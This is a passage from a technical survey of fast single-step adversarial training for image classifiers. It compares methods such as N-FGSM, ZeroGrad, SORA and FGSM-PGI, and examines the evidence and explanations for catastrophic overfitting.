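A longer step increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy, and the noise range has little effect on either until training collapses. More noise allows longer steps without collapse. With noise of 8/255, training with a step of 12/255 also collapsed. The noise distribution seems not to matter, since Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gave nearly the same results.

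The middle cell also shows the effect of clipping alone. It uses the same noise range and step size as Wong and colleagues' first FGSM-RS run, which used clipping and reached 85.32% clean and 44.01% robust accuracy. Without clipping, robust accuracy was about four points higher and clean accuracy almost four points lower, although the two results come from different papers.

N-FGSM is hard to reconcile with the view that random starts work only by shortening the perturbation. Its average perturbation is equivalent to 12.2 units per pixel value, compared with 8 for plain FGSM, yet it doesn't collapse. Even measured from the noisy image, where the attack computes the gradient, the step is exactly 8 units, the same as in plain FGSM. When de Jorge and colleagues lengthened the FGSM step without adding noise, robust accuracy stayed at zero, so a larger perturbation doesn't help by itself. Evidently,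 either a shorter perturbation or strong noise can prevent collapse. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that the noise keeps the loss close to linear around each image, so that a single gradient remains a good guide.

N-FGSM's default settings do not work everywhere. It needed k = 3ε on SVHN, a dataset of street-level photos of house numbers, at a budget of 12/255, and k = 4ε with a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. On a longer training schedule, N-FGSM did not collapse, but its robustness fell from 48.48% at the best checkpoint to 36.56% at the last, a gradual decline called robust overfitting.

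### ZeroGrad: dropping small gradient components

Because FGSM uses only signs, a gradient component of 0.00001 moves its pixel as far as a component of 0.1 does, although it promises a far smaller rise in the loss. Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021), in *ZeroGrad*, argue that these small components play a key part in the collapse, and set them to zero before the FGSM step:

$$\hat g_i = \begin{cases} g_i & \text{if } |g_i| \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

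The attack then uses sign(ĝ), so a pixel value with a small component takes no gradient step. The threshold τ is a quantile of the component sizes, so a quantile of 0.3 would drop the smallest 30%. Dropping them reduces the predicted loss only slightly, and presumably removes the steps most likely to point the wrong way, since a small component can easily change sign once the other pixels have moved. Finding the quantile requires a sort but no extra pass through the network.

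De Jorge and colleagues tested ZeroGrad alongside the other methods at several budgets. They chose its quantile separately for each budget, by robust accuracy, which favours it over methods with fixed settings. Robust accuracy was as follows:

| Training | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 67.11% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-RS | 66.12% | 46.08% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
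| FGSM-CKPT | 60.51% | 33.01% | 13.11% | 1.88% |
| ZeroGrad | 67.32% | 47.08% | 27.41% | 13.06% |
| N-FGSM | 67.09% | 48.12% | 36.43% | 27.67% |
| PGD-10 | 68.29% | 51.33% | 39.93% | 32.22% |

ZeroGrad avoided collapse at every budget, but above 8/255 it fell increasingly far behind N-FGSM. Training it at 16/255 instead of 8/255 slightly lowered its robust accuracy against 8/255 attacks, to 45.63%.

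### Choosing the step size for each image

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, by Hoki Kim, Woojin Lee and Jaewook Lee (2021), introduced FGSM-CKPT, the remaining method in the table, which also appears in benchmarks as SSAT. It addresses cases where the network misclassifies an image partway along the FGSM step but classifies it correctly at the end. Training only on the end point would miss the adversarial example in between.

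The method first computes the FGSM-RS perturbation $\delta_{RS}$ and then tests c evenly spaced points along it:

$$\delta = \frac{j}{c}\,\delta_{RS}$$

where j is the smallest number from 1 to c for which the network misclassifies the image, or c if there is none. With c = 3, the network sees the image with one third, two thirds and all of the perturbation, and trains on the first version that fools it. These checks need only forward computations. By de Jorge and colleagues' count, they raise the cost from two passes per batch to three.

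The rule gives weak training examples for difficult images, because a small perturbation is enough to make the network misclassify them. That probably explains why, at 8/255, FGSM-CKPT had the highest clean accuracy in the table, 89.02%, but only 33.01% robust accuracy. Pan and Yao found the same pattern on CIFAR-100, with 66.79% clean accuracy and 18.83% under AutoAttack.

De Jorge and colleagues then dropped the checks and multiplied the FGSM-RS perturbation by a random factor between 0 and 1. This took no extra passes, avoided collapse at every budget they tried, and beat FGSM-CKPT on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Varying the step size therefore seems to matter more than searching for the right one.

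Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PLOS ONE*, also choose a step size for each image, but they use information already available during the attack. According to *SORA*, they base the step size on the similarity between the starting noise and the gradient direction. A step of +8 moves a pixel by a total of 13 if the starting noise was +5, but by only 3 if it was −5. A fixed step size therefore produces total perturbations of very different lengths, and basing the step size on similarity can compensate for this.

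### SORA: a step size from curvature

*SORA*, presented at ICML 2026, sets the step size from the curvature of the loss. Curvature is second-order information because it describes how the gradient changes. Computing it directly requires the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives, which has 3,072 rows and columns for a CIFAR-10 image. SORA instead estimates the quantity it needs from two gradients, which takes little computation beyond what training already does.

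The attack computes the gradient g at the randomly perturbed image and moves in the direction p = sign(g). At that point the slope of the loss along p is the sum of the absolute values of g, written ‖g‖₁. The network then makes its usual pass on the finished adversarial example to update the weights. Continuing the backward computation through one more layer, down to the pixels, gives a second gradient g′. The ratio of the two slopes is

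$$r = \frac{p^\top g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

If the loss is a straight line, r is 1. If the loss flattens along the way, r is below 1, and if the step has gone past a peak, r is negative. On a parabola the slope changes at a constant rate, so if it falls from 1 to r over a distance α₀, it reaches zero at α₀/(1 − r). That is the peak, and the best place for the attack to stop:

$$\alpha^* = \min\left(\alpha_{\max},\ \frac{\alpha_0}{1-r}\right) \quad \text{for } r < 1, \qquad \alpha^* = \alpha_{\max} \quad \text{otherwise}$$

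SORA fixes α₀ at 0.02, about 5 units on the 255 scale, and $\alpha_{\max}$ at 2ε, or 16 units. The step size α* is about 10 units if the slope halves and about 5 if it falls to zero. If at least 68% of the slope remains, α* is capped at 16. SORA then moves each pixel value by a random distance between 0 and α* and clips the result only to the valid image range.

The second gradient is computed too late to set the step size for its own batch. SORA therefore adds r to a moving average, with a weight of 5% for the newest batch, and uses the resulting step size on the next batch. This assumes that the model's weights change little between updates and that different batches have similar curvature. All images in a batch also share one α*. This approach keeps SORA at two passes per batch, and the only significant added computation is the first layer's share of the backward pass.

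On CIFAR-10 the curvature estimate turned out to be almost idle. After a few early batches, SORA used the maximum of 16 units throughout, so in practice it ran as a random start followed by random steps averaging 8 units, without clipping to the budget. On PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, it kept adjusting the step size during training. Results for a PreAct ResNet-18 on PathMNIST and on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 8/255 were as follows:

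| Training | PathMNIST clean | PathMNIST AutoAttack | ImageNet-100 clean | ImageNet-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

N-FGSM fails almost completely on PathMNIST, which shows how much its success depends on the dataset. The comparison used settings chosen on other data in earlier work, but a search for better settings found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and the standard datasets.

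*SORA* reports that removing the curvature-based step size on PathMNIST lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random step lengths lowered it only to 45.35%. On this dataset, adapting the step size to the network's state improved robustness far more than varying it at random.

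## Catastrophic overfitting: how it shows and why it happens

In catastrophic overfitting, a network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks partway through training but still resists the one-step attack it trains on. Wong and colleagues named the problem. Most choices of noise and step size in one-step attacks are meant to prevent it. Researchers still disagree about its cause.

### How a run collapses

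Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a typical case while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255. For more than 20 epochs, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so FGSM's single step was finding nearly the worst perturbation within that limit. Then, around epoch 23, the model lost its robustness to PGD within a single epoch.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated the experiment and saved the weights every 100 batches, or about four times per epoch. In three runs the collapse came at epochs 19 to 21. The table shows the change in each record from the last measurement before the collapse to the first one after it.

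| Measurement | Andriushchenko and Flammarion, one epoch | Pan, 100 batches |
|---|---|---|
| PGD accuracy | 40.1% → 0.0% | 44% → 11% |
| FGSM accuracy | 43.5% → 86.7% | – |
| Clean accuracy | – | 73% → 80% |
| Cosine between training-attack and PGD directions | – | 0.82 → 0.00 |

Anyone who watched only clean accuracy and the training attack would conclude that the network had just improved.

Pan saved checkpoints every 25 batches and found that the fall took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. About 16% of the initially robust validation images became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image did. These images started with a smaller margin between the correct logit and the highest wrong one, with a median of 1.02 compared with 1.62 for the others. In a second, independently trained network, images became vulnerable in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

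Jia and colleagues instead tracked the training attack's success rate, the share of adversarial examples that the network misclassifies, over 110 epochs on CIFAR-10. It fell sharply at epoch 20 with plain FGSM and at epoch 74 with FGSM-RS, and PGD-10 accuracy fell with it. With two-step PGD training, the network stayed robust and still misclassified some of the attack's examples at the end. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw both two-step PGD training and free training collapse at larger perturbation budgets.

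The warning sign is a sudden drop in the attack success rate. A low rate isn't a problem in itself, because a network that fits its training set well also resists attacks on it.

### Why one step stops working

A loss with one variable is enough to show how FGSM can fail. Let the perturbation δ range from −1 to 1, and let the loss be

$$L(\delta) = 2\delta - 2\delta^2$$

At the clean image, δ = 0, the loss is 0 and its slope is 2, so FGSM's linear approximation predicts that a full step to δ = 1 will raise the loss to 2. But L(1) = 2 − 2 = 0, the same as the clean loss. The loss peaks at δ = 0.5, where the slope is zero and the loss is 0.5. On the usual scale, FGSM changes the pixel by 8 units without raising the loss, while a change of 4 units would maximize it. PGD with steps of 0.25 moves to δ = 0.25, then to 0.5, and stays there.

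An FGSM example at δ = 1 is no harder than the clean image, so training on it amounts to ordinary training. This fits the rise in clean accuracy that Pan measured. The problem persists because training never uses the point at 0.5, so nothing brings the loss there back down.

### Why a three-step attack can miss the collapse

In Pan's experiment, PGD with three steps of 2/255 also failed to detect the collapse. Accuracy under this attack rose to 86% while PGD-10 was defeating the network. The parabola above cannot explain this, because three steps, each a quarter of the budget, would reach the parabola's peak.

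Pan attributes the result to gradient masking. In his account, the network's logits saturate, which makes the loss so flat in places that an attack with few steps gets stuck, while one with more steps still finds the decision boundary.

How far an attack moves the input may also matter. *SORA* reports a collapsed network's FGSM accuracy at a range of attack sizes, and it was low at 2/255 but high at 6/255. A PGD attack that takes three steps of 2/255 in the same direction ends at 6/255. It could pass through the vulnerable region and stop beyond it, where the network classifies correctly again. Because PGD normally returns only its last point, it would then miss the errors along the way.

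Even a ten-step PGD attack can be too weak to show the full extent of the collapse. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network at 16/255 with FGSM-MEP, which starts each attack from a perturbation built up over earlier epochs. After the collapse, the network's accuracy was 80.03% under FGSM, 11.40% under PGD-10, 3.74% under PGD-50 and 0.08% under AutoAttack.

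### Detecting it during training

Pan defines catastrophic overfitting by criteria that anyone can check against a training log. PGD-10 accuracy on validation images must fall by more than 30 points in one epoch and stay below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy remains above 30%. Measuring PGD-10 accuracy takes fairly little compute. With 1,000 validation images in batches of 128, it needs about 80 passes, compared with nearly 800 for an epoch of one-step training on CIFAR-10.

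This definition identifies a collapse only after it has happened. Measurements taken once per epoch don't seem to predict one. Pan tried using the variance and autocorrelation of logged accuracy curves, which gave a warning in only 3 of 11 runs that later collapsed. The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy didn't help either, because gaps of 15 points also appear in healthy runs.

Measurements at individual batches do give some warning of catastrophic overfitting. In Pan's runs, the cosine between the training-attack direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy dropped. Computing a PGD direction takes a lot of computation, so *SORA* proposes a measure that needs less, called PertAlign. PertAlign is the cosine between two image gradients, one from the start of the attack and one from the end. SORA also uses these gradients to set its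 step size. In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated.

*Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) uses the length of perturbations to detect catastrophic overfitting. A Frank-Wolfe attack takes a weighted average of full-sized sign steps, so a pixel whose gradient changes sign between steps is changed by less than the budget allows. When FGSM training collapsed at around epoch 23, these perturbations became much shorter. The collapse was detectable this way even with a two-step attack that fooled the network on only 16% of images.

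One of Pan's runs overfitted catastrophically without showing any of these signs. It used a stronger one-step method, and at the end of training its PGD-10 accuracy on validation images was 59.2% and its cosine was a healthy 0.854. On test images, its accuracy was 25.6% under PGD-50 and about 7.6% under AutoAttack. Pan suggests that the network had memorised the validation distribution, but this is hard to reconcile with the validation set being held out of training. Clean accuracy had risen to 92.6%, however, compared with about 80% in runs of the same method without catastrophic overfitting.

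### Robust overfitting is a different failure

Models can also lose robustness slowly during adversarial training. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, by Rice, Wong and Kolter, drew attention to robust overfitting, a gradual decline in robust accuracy on test images as training continues. It affects both multi-step and one-step training. N-FGSM, a one-step method, loses robustness this way on a long schedule.

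In robust overfitting, the network fits its training images too closely, so it stays robust on them but does worse on new ones. Catastrophic overfitting removes robustness even on the training images, because the network fits the training attack too closely and fails against other attacks. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021), which introduced FGSM-CKPT, measured PGD-7 accuracy on the training batches over 200 epochs. That accuracy approached 100% with multi-step training but collapsed with FGSM-RS.

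Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that preventing the sudden collapse does not prevent the slow decline. When they added a penalty that keeps the loss close to linear, FGSM training ran for up to 200 epochs without collapsing, but training beyond 30 epochs still made the network slightly less robust on test images. They therefore treat the two as separate problems.

Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, argues that ordinary overfitting, robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting all involve networks memorising particular training patterns too strongly, and that a single framework can reduce all three. Even if they share this tendency, they are different failures, because a remedy can remove one and leave another in place.

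### Loss of local linearity

FGSM relies on the gradient staying the same throughout the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore measure how far the gradient changes direction when the image moves to a random point in the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\;\eta\sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\epsilon,\epsilon)^d}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

They call this quantity gradient alignment. It is 1 if the loss is linear within the budget, and near 0 if the two gradients are typically at right angles. For the parabola above, the slope has the same sign as at the clean image for three quarters of the values of δ and the opposite sign for the rest, so gradient alignment is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. In their ResNet-18, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the epoch when the collapse occurred.

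To find the cause of the change, they trained a much simpler network, with one convolutional layer of four filters, at a budget of 10/255. It collapsed in the same way. One filter had become a version of the Laplace filter, an edge detector known to amplify fine noise, and its weights had grown far larger than the other filters'. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 back to its pre-collapse value of 0.71.

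For a network with a single filter, gradient alignment has a simple formula. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the filter is active on patch i of the clean image and 0 otherwise, let $b_i$ be the same for the noisy image, and let $u_i$ be the outgoing weight for that patch. Then

$$\cos = \frac{\sum_i u_i^2\, a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2\, a_i \;\sum_i u_i^2\, b_i}}$$

Suppose an image has 1,000 patches with equal weights. The Laplace filter responds weakly to smooth patches, so it might be active on only 20 of them. Noise activates it on about half of all patches, say 500, of which 10 were active before. The cosine is then 10/√(20 × 500) = 0.1.

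The same analysis explains why FGSM training works at first. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that a very wide one-layer network with random initial weights has a gradient alignment of at least 0.5, and that this lower bound is close to 1 for small budgets. Their ResNet-18 started training with an alignment of 0.85.

This account describes precisely how the one-step attack fails, and penalties on non-linearity work well enough to suggest that it is a necessary part of the collapse. The account does not explain why training makes the loss non-linear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters responsible in deep networks. On ImageNet at 6/255, they also found that FGSM-RS lost its gradient alignment and robustness after three epochs while plain FGSM did not, the reverse of what they saw on smaller images. They did not repeat the ImageNet experiment with other random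 seeds.

### Distorted decision boundaries

Kim and colleagues studied the same change through the network's decisions. They take the images that the network classifies correctly both without an attack and after a full FGSM step, and call this set $S_N$. Distortion is the share of $S_N$ that a shorter step in the same direction can fool:

$$d = \frac{\big|\{x \in S_N : f(x + k\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)) \neq y \ \text{for some } 0<k<1\}\big|}{|S_N|}$$

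Here f(x) is the class that the network predicts. In practice, the check uses 100 points along the step. In the parabola example, if the network makes a mistake whenever the loss exceeds 0.4, it is wrong for δ between about 0.28 and 0.72 and right for smaller and larger δ, so the image counts as distorted.

In an FGSM-RS run, distortion appeared at epoch 22, just as PGD-7 accuracy fell. It disappeared between epochs 45 and 72, and robustness returned. The distortion then came back, and the network never recovered. Two multi-step methods, PGD-2 and TRADES, never showed distortion. During the final collapse, PGD-7's perturbations became smaller and the squared gradient norm rose to about 35 times its earlier value. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) found the same kind of distorted interval in an FGSM-trained network.

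*SORA* also shows that a collapsed network can be vulnerable in more than one interval of step sizes. Its collapsed network failed at 2/255 and −6/255 but was accurate at 6/255 and −2/255, where a minus sign means a step against the gradient sign.

Kim and colleagues attribute the collapse to the fixed length of the FGSM step, which leaves shorter distances out of training. If they are right, training on shorter steps as well should prevent the collapse, and both FGSM-CKPT and the randomly scaled steps that de Jorge and colleagues tested do.

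*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) reports that when FGSM-RS was run on separate subsets of CIFAR-10 with increasingly long steps, training collapsed first on the subsets whose images had large gradient norms. The safe step length therefore seems to depend on the image.

But a fixed length cannot be the whole cause, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion's PGD-10 training also worked when every perturbation had the maximum length. Catastrophic overfitting seems to require both a long step and a direction chosen from a single gradient. The timing evidence is also limited, because distortion and the loss of robustness appear together. A network with a distorted boundary is by definition vulnerable to smaller perturbations, so measuring the distortion is nearly the same as measuring the failure itself.

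The recovery between epochs 45 and 72 shows that the collapse is reversible. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes an earlier remedy that relies on this, switching to multi-step PGD when robustness falls and returning to FGSM after it recovers. According to the paper, nobody had explained why temporary PGD training repairs the network.

### Features in the data that induce the collapse

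Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, tried to cause the collapse deliberately. They added a pattern to every CIFAR-10 image that depended only on its class:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y)$$

Each pattern v(y) consists of +1 and −1 values in broad, smooth shapes, and β sets its strength. With β = 6/255, every pixel value moves up or down by 6 units, with the same changes for all cat images. The patterns are easy to learn, and each identifies its class perfectly. An attacker with budget ε can weaken or remove them, depending on how β compares with ε.

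At budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, plain FGSM training does not collapse on the original images. On the altered images, the result depended on β:

- When β was much smaller than ε, robustness was about the same as on the original data.
- When β was much larger than ε, the network was very robust, because the patterns alone were enough to classify images under attack.
- When β was close to ε, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero.

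Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues then checked what the network had learned, using β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255. They tested it on images with the correct patterns, images without patterns, and images with the pattern of another class. A network that uses only the patterns should fail on the last two sets.

The network trained with PGD used both the original image content and the patterns, while the one trained ordinarily used only the patterns. The network trained with FGSM behaved like the PGD one until about epoch 8, when its robustness collapsed. After that it behaved like the ordinarily trained one, and its accuracy fell on images without the correct pattern.

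One explanation is that catastrophic overfitting is a learning shortcut, in which the network reaches high accuracy with easy features that an attacker can change instead of learning robust features that are harder to find. A mildly robust pattern added to the images is the critical case because the network can classify them using the pattern alone, but has to combine it with the original image content to classify them robustly.

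This experiment provides the strongest causal evidence for any of these explanations, because changing only the data triggers the collapse. The effect also appeared on CIFAR-100, SVHN, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet-100, with a wide ResNet, and with perturbations measured by the ℓ2 norm (straight-line distance). It is less clear what plays the role of these patterns in ordinary photographs. Robust and non-robust features are not labelled in real images, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues note that identifying them would amount to solving adversarial robustness.

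### Perturbations that act like a backdoor trigger

Zhao and colleagues look for the shortcut in the perturbation instead of the image. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a small mark, called a trigger, to some training images so that the network later assigns a chosen class to any image with that mark. A related technique makes data "unlearnable" by adding perturbations to all training images without changing their labels. The network learns the perturbations and performs badly on clean images.

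Something similar could happen in one-step training. FGSM computes its gradient from the correct label, so the perturbation can contain information about that label. If all cat images receive similar perturbations, the network can learn to recognise the perturbation instead of the cat.

To test this, Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and added a loss term that pushes new perturbations away from their class average. With a budget of 16/255, ordinary FGSM-RS training ended with 0.00% accuracy under PGD-50, while training with the extra term did not collapse and ended with 21.00%. The term also prevented collapse with FGSM-MEP, on CIFAR-100 and on a second network architecture. Zhao and colleagues take these results as confirmation that perturbations contain class-specific triggers.

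The loss term prevents collapse, but this doesn't establish that triggers cause it. Adding random noise to the attack also prevents collapse, so the loss term could work by changing the perturbations without removing any trigger. Other evidence from the same experiments counts against triggers as the cause. Triggers need to differ between classes, but in collapsed networks the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely, while in healthy ones they were distinct. Zhao and colleagues interpret the overlap as a sign of a separate pathway through the network that handles adversarial inputs. They also say that triggers contribute "only marginally" to the perturbations with FGSM-MEP.

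If the perturbation revealed the class, the network should classify FGSM examples more accurately than images with random noise. Zhao and colleagues report that it does so on training images. On CIFAR-10 test images, however, the collapsed FGSM-RS network classified 83.16% of the noisy images correctly and only 76.62% of the FGSM examples. The class information in the perturbation may therefore matter mostly on images the network has memorised.

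The comparison with backdoors suggested a repair, because defenders often remove a backdoor by briefly retraining the network on clean data. One epoch on clean images brought collapsed networks out of catastrophic overfitting, but the collapse tended to return once one-step training resumed. Zhao and colleagues also found that some weights in the collapsed networks were far from the average size in their layer, and penalizing these outliers prevented the collapse.

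### Weight drift that the training loss barely registers

Pan's explanation concerns the path of the weights during training. Alongside the ordinary weights w, he kept an exponential moving average $\bar w$, which takes 99.95% of its value from the previous average and 0.05% from the current weights at every batch. It therefore reflects roughly the last 2,000 batches. During the 100 batches in which the ordinary weights lost most of their robustness, the averaged weights kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44% to 46%. (Pan had to recompute the batch normalisation statistics first. Without that step the averaged network performs no better than chance.)

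He then examined networks on the straight line between the two sets of weights:

$$w(\alpha) = \bar w + \alpha\,(w - \bar w)$$

This gives the averaged weights at α = 0 and the ordinary weights at α = 1. For each network on the line, he recomputed the one-step attack and measured the training loss. He did this for 12 pairs of checkpoints, six before the collapse and six after.

The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along each line, and it was no lower at the collapsed end. On the six lines from after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value, most steeply for α between 0.6 and 0.8. Pan concludes that the collapsed network isn't a better solution to the training problem. In his account, training noise moves the weights in a direction that hardly changes the training loss, so no gradient pulls them back. The average stays robust because random movements partly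 cancel out.

The loss may look flat partly because of how he measured it. His training protocol uses label smoothing of 0.4, which trains the network to give the correct class a probability of 0.64 and each of the other nine 0.04. A network that does this perfectly has a loss of about 1.44, and one that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30. If the measured loss includes this smoothing, a change of 7.5% is about a sixth of the range between them, which is small but not negligible. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a doubling of FGSM accuracy, which also suggests that the loss on FGSM examples can fall considerably during a collapse.

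A bigger problem is that the random-drift account does not fit plain FGSM training, which Pan used for these measurements. He acknowledges that its weights drift with a persistent bias, which eventually shifts their average too. In four of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from an earlier benchmark of various fast methods, the averaged weights also collapsed, 6 to 24 epochs later. On CIFAR-100, they collapsed in all nine runs for which he could recover the timing.

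### Which explanations fit together

Gradient alignment and boundary distortion describe the same curved loss. In the parabola example, the curve's shape causes the gradient to change and leaves the model vulnerable to some steps smaller than the full one. The other three explanations address why training produces that shape, and they do not all agree.

The data-feature and backdoor explanations both attribute the collapse to a shortcut, but the first locates the cue in the image and the second in the perturbation. Both could be partly right. A network might detect the perturbation well enough to cancel the training attack, and then rely on easy, non-robust features of the image. Lin also attributes the collapse to shortcuts that only appear robust, and disrupts them by perturbing the network's weights during training.

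Researchers agree less about where in the network the change occurs. In the four-filter network, a single filter accounted for most of it. In a ResNet-18, Pan restored the layers that held the largest fifth of the weight change to their values before the collapse, but PGD-10 accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. This suggests that removing a few faulty parts will not repair a deep network, though it does not rule out the outlying weights of Zhao and colleagues, which could be spread over many layers.

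The shortcut explanations conflict most sharply with random drift. A shortcut should lower the training loss, so training would push the network towards it, while drift requires the loss to stay almost constant. For plain FGSM training, most of the evidence suggests that training pushes the network towards collapse. FGSM accuracy rises sharply, the averaged weights move in the same direction, and Pan's three runs collapsed within two epochs of one another. Adding suitable patterns to the images also reliably triggers the collapse.

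Chance seems to matter more for methods that already suppress much of this push. Pan's one-step method, which adds penalties to the training loss, collapsed in two of four runs with identical settings. Its averaged weights stayed robust in such cases, and he uses them to reset the network. The same reset does not work for plain FGSM training.

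## Starting the attack from stored perturbations

In PGD training, each attack step continues from where the previous one stopped. One-step methods discard the perturbation after every weight update and start again from the clean image or random noise when the same image comes up in the next epoch. If training kept the perturbation and started from it the next time, the attack could build up over several epochs while still computing only one gradient per image per epoch.

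Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed starting attacks from stored perturbations in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*. A network changes little from one epoch to the next, and they showed that adversarial examples made in one epoch tend to still fool the network in later ones. Their method, ATTA, stores each image's perturbation, adds it back when the image returns, and takes one or a few more gradient steps from there. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they reported that ATTA trained 12 to 14 times faster than multi-step training and reached comparable robustness.

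Jia and colleagues had a different reason for trying stored perturbations. In their experiments, two-step PGD training stayed robust where FGSM training collapsed. Two-step PGD is the same as FGSM started from an FGSM perturbation, but computing that start takes an extra pass. Reusing a perturbation from earlier in the run avoids the extra pass, so they tried several ways of doing this. They call this family of methods FGSM-PGI, for prior-guided initialisation.

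### Previous batch, previous epoch, all epochs

The simplest versions replace the random start of FGSM-RS with an old perturbation:

$$\delta_{adv} = \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta_{pgi} + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_{pgi}, y)),\,-\epsilon,\,\epsilon\big)$$

Here $\delta_{pgi}$ is the stored start and $\delta_{adv}$ the perturbation that the network trains on. FGSM-BP takes $\delta_{pgi}$ from the previous batch, so the perturbation made for one image becomes the start for an unrelated one. FGSM-EP takes it from the same image in the previous epoch. For each batch, FGSM-EP goes through these steps:

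1. Look up the stored perturbation of every image in the batch. In the first epoch, draw it at random from the budget.
2. Run a pass on the images with these perturbations added, and take the sign of the image gradient.
3. Step by α along the sign, clip to the budget, and store the result for the next epoch.
4. Run a second pass on the finished adversarial examples and update the weights.

The next table tracks the earlier red value of 120 through three epochs of FGSM-EP, with ε = 8 and a step of 8. The gradient signs are made up for the example.

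| Epoch | Start | Gradient sign there | Finished perturbation | Value in the training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 (random) | + | +8 (clipped from +11) | 128 |
| 2 | +8 | − | 0 | 120 |
| 3 | 0 | − | −8 | 112 |

If the sign had stayed positive, the pixel would have stayed at 128, as it does in a PGD attack that has reached the edge of the budget. Unlike in PGD, the weights change between steps, so each step follows the gradient of a slightly different network. Once a perturbation value has reached an edge, steps of 8 can only take it to −8, 0 or +8, the same three values that free training uses.

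In FGSM-BP, each row of such a table would belong to a different image. FGSM-BP applies each perturbation in its buffer to about 390 images per epoch and updates it with a gradient step for each image, so the perturbation may develop a pattern that raises the loss for images in general.

FGSM-MEP tries to use the whole history of an image. It keeps a running sum m of gradient signs alongside a start η:

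$$g_t = \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta_{t-1}, y)), \qquad m_t = \mu\, m_{t-1} + g_t$$

$$\delta_t = \mathrm{clip}(\eta_{t-1} + \alpha\, g_t,\,-\epsilon,\,\epsilon), \qquad \eta_t = \mathrm{clip}(\eta_{t-1} + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(m_t),\,-\epsilon,\,\epsilon)$$

The network trains on $\delta_t$, which follows the newest gradient, while the next epoch's attack starts from $\eta_t$, which follows the decayed sum of gradient signs. The decay factor μ, which Jia and colleagues set to 0.3, controls how quickly old signs lose influence.

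### Whether the momentum changes anything

For the pixel in the table, the sum is 1 after the first epoch, 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 after the second, and 0.3 × (−0.7) − 1 = −1.21 after the third. The sum has the same sign as the gradient in each epoch (+, − and −), so FGSM-MEP stores +8, 0 and −8, as FGSM-EP does.

This is true of every pixel. With μ = 0.3, all the old signs together can contribute at most

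$$0.3 + 0.3^2 + 0.3^3 + \dots = \frac{0.3}{1-0.3} \approx 0.43$$

and the newest sign contributes 1. The newest sign therefore always decides the outcome, except where the gradient is exactly zero. As printed, FGSM-MEP and FGSM-EP are the same algorithm, and they remain so for any μ up to 0.5.

Jia and colleagues list the steps of FGSM-MEP, with the same update, in their *Supplementary Material for “Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training”*. They also tried values of μ from 0.1 to 1.0 and found that 0.3 worked best under every attack. However, the printed equations imply that results for values from 0.1 to 0.5 should differ only by chance.

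On CIFAR-10, FGSM-MEP beat FGSM-EP under AutoAttack by 0.60 points without the penalty that Jia and colleagues add to the training loss, and by 1.06 points with it. The lead was 1.28 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.20 points on Tiny-ImageNet. However, the best-checkpoint results for FGSM-BP and FGSM-EP on Tiny-ImageNet are identical in all six accuracy columns, so one of those rows is probably a copying error.

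Chance could produce leads of this size. Jia and colleagues don't report how much results vary across repeated runs, and the best and last checkpoints of one FGSM-EP run on CIFAR-10 differed by 1.11 points. But the same method leads every time, which suggests a real difference between the programs they ran.

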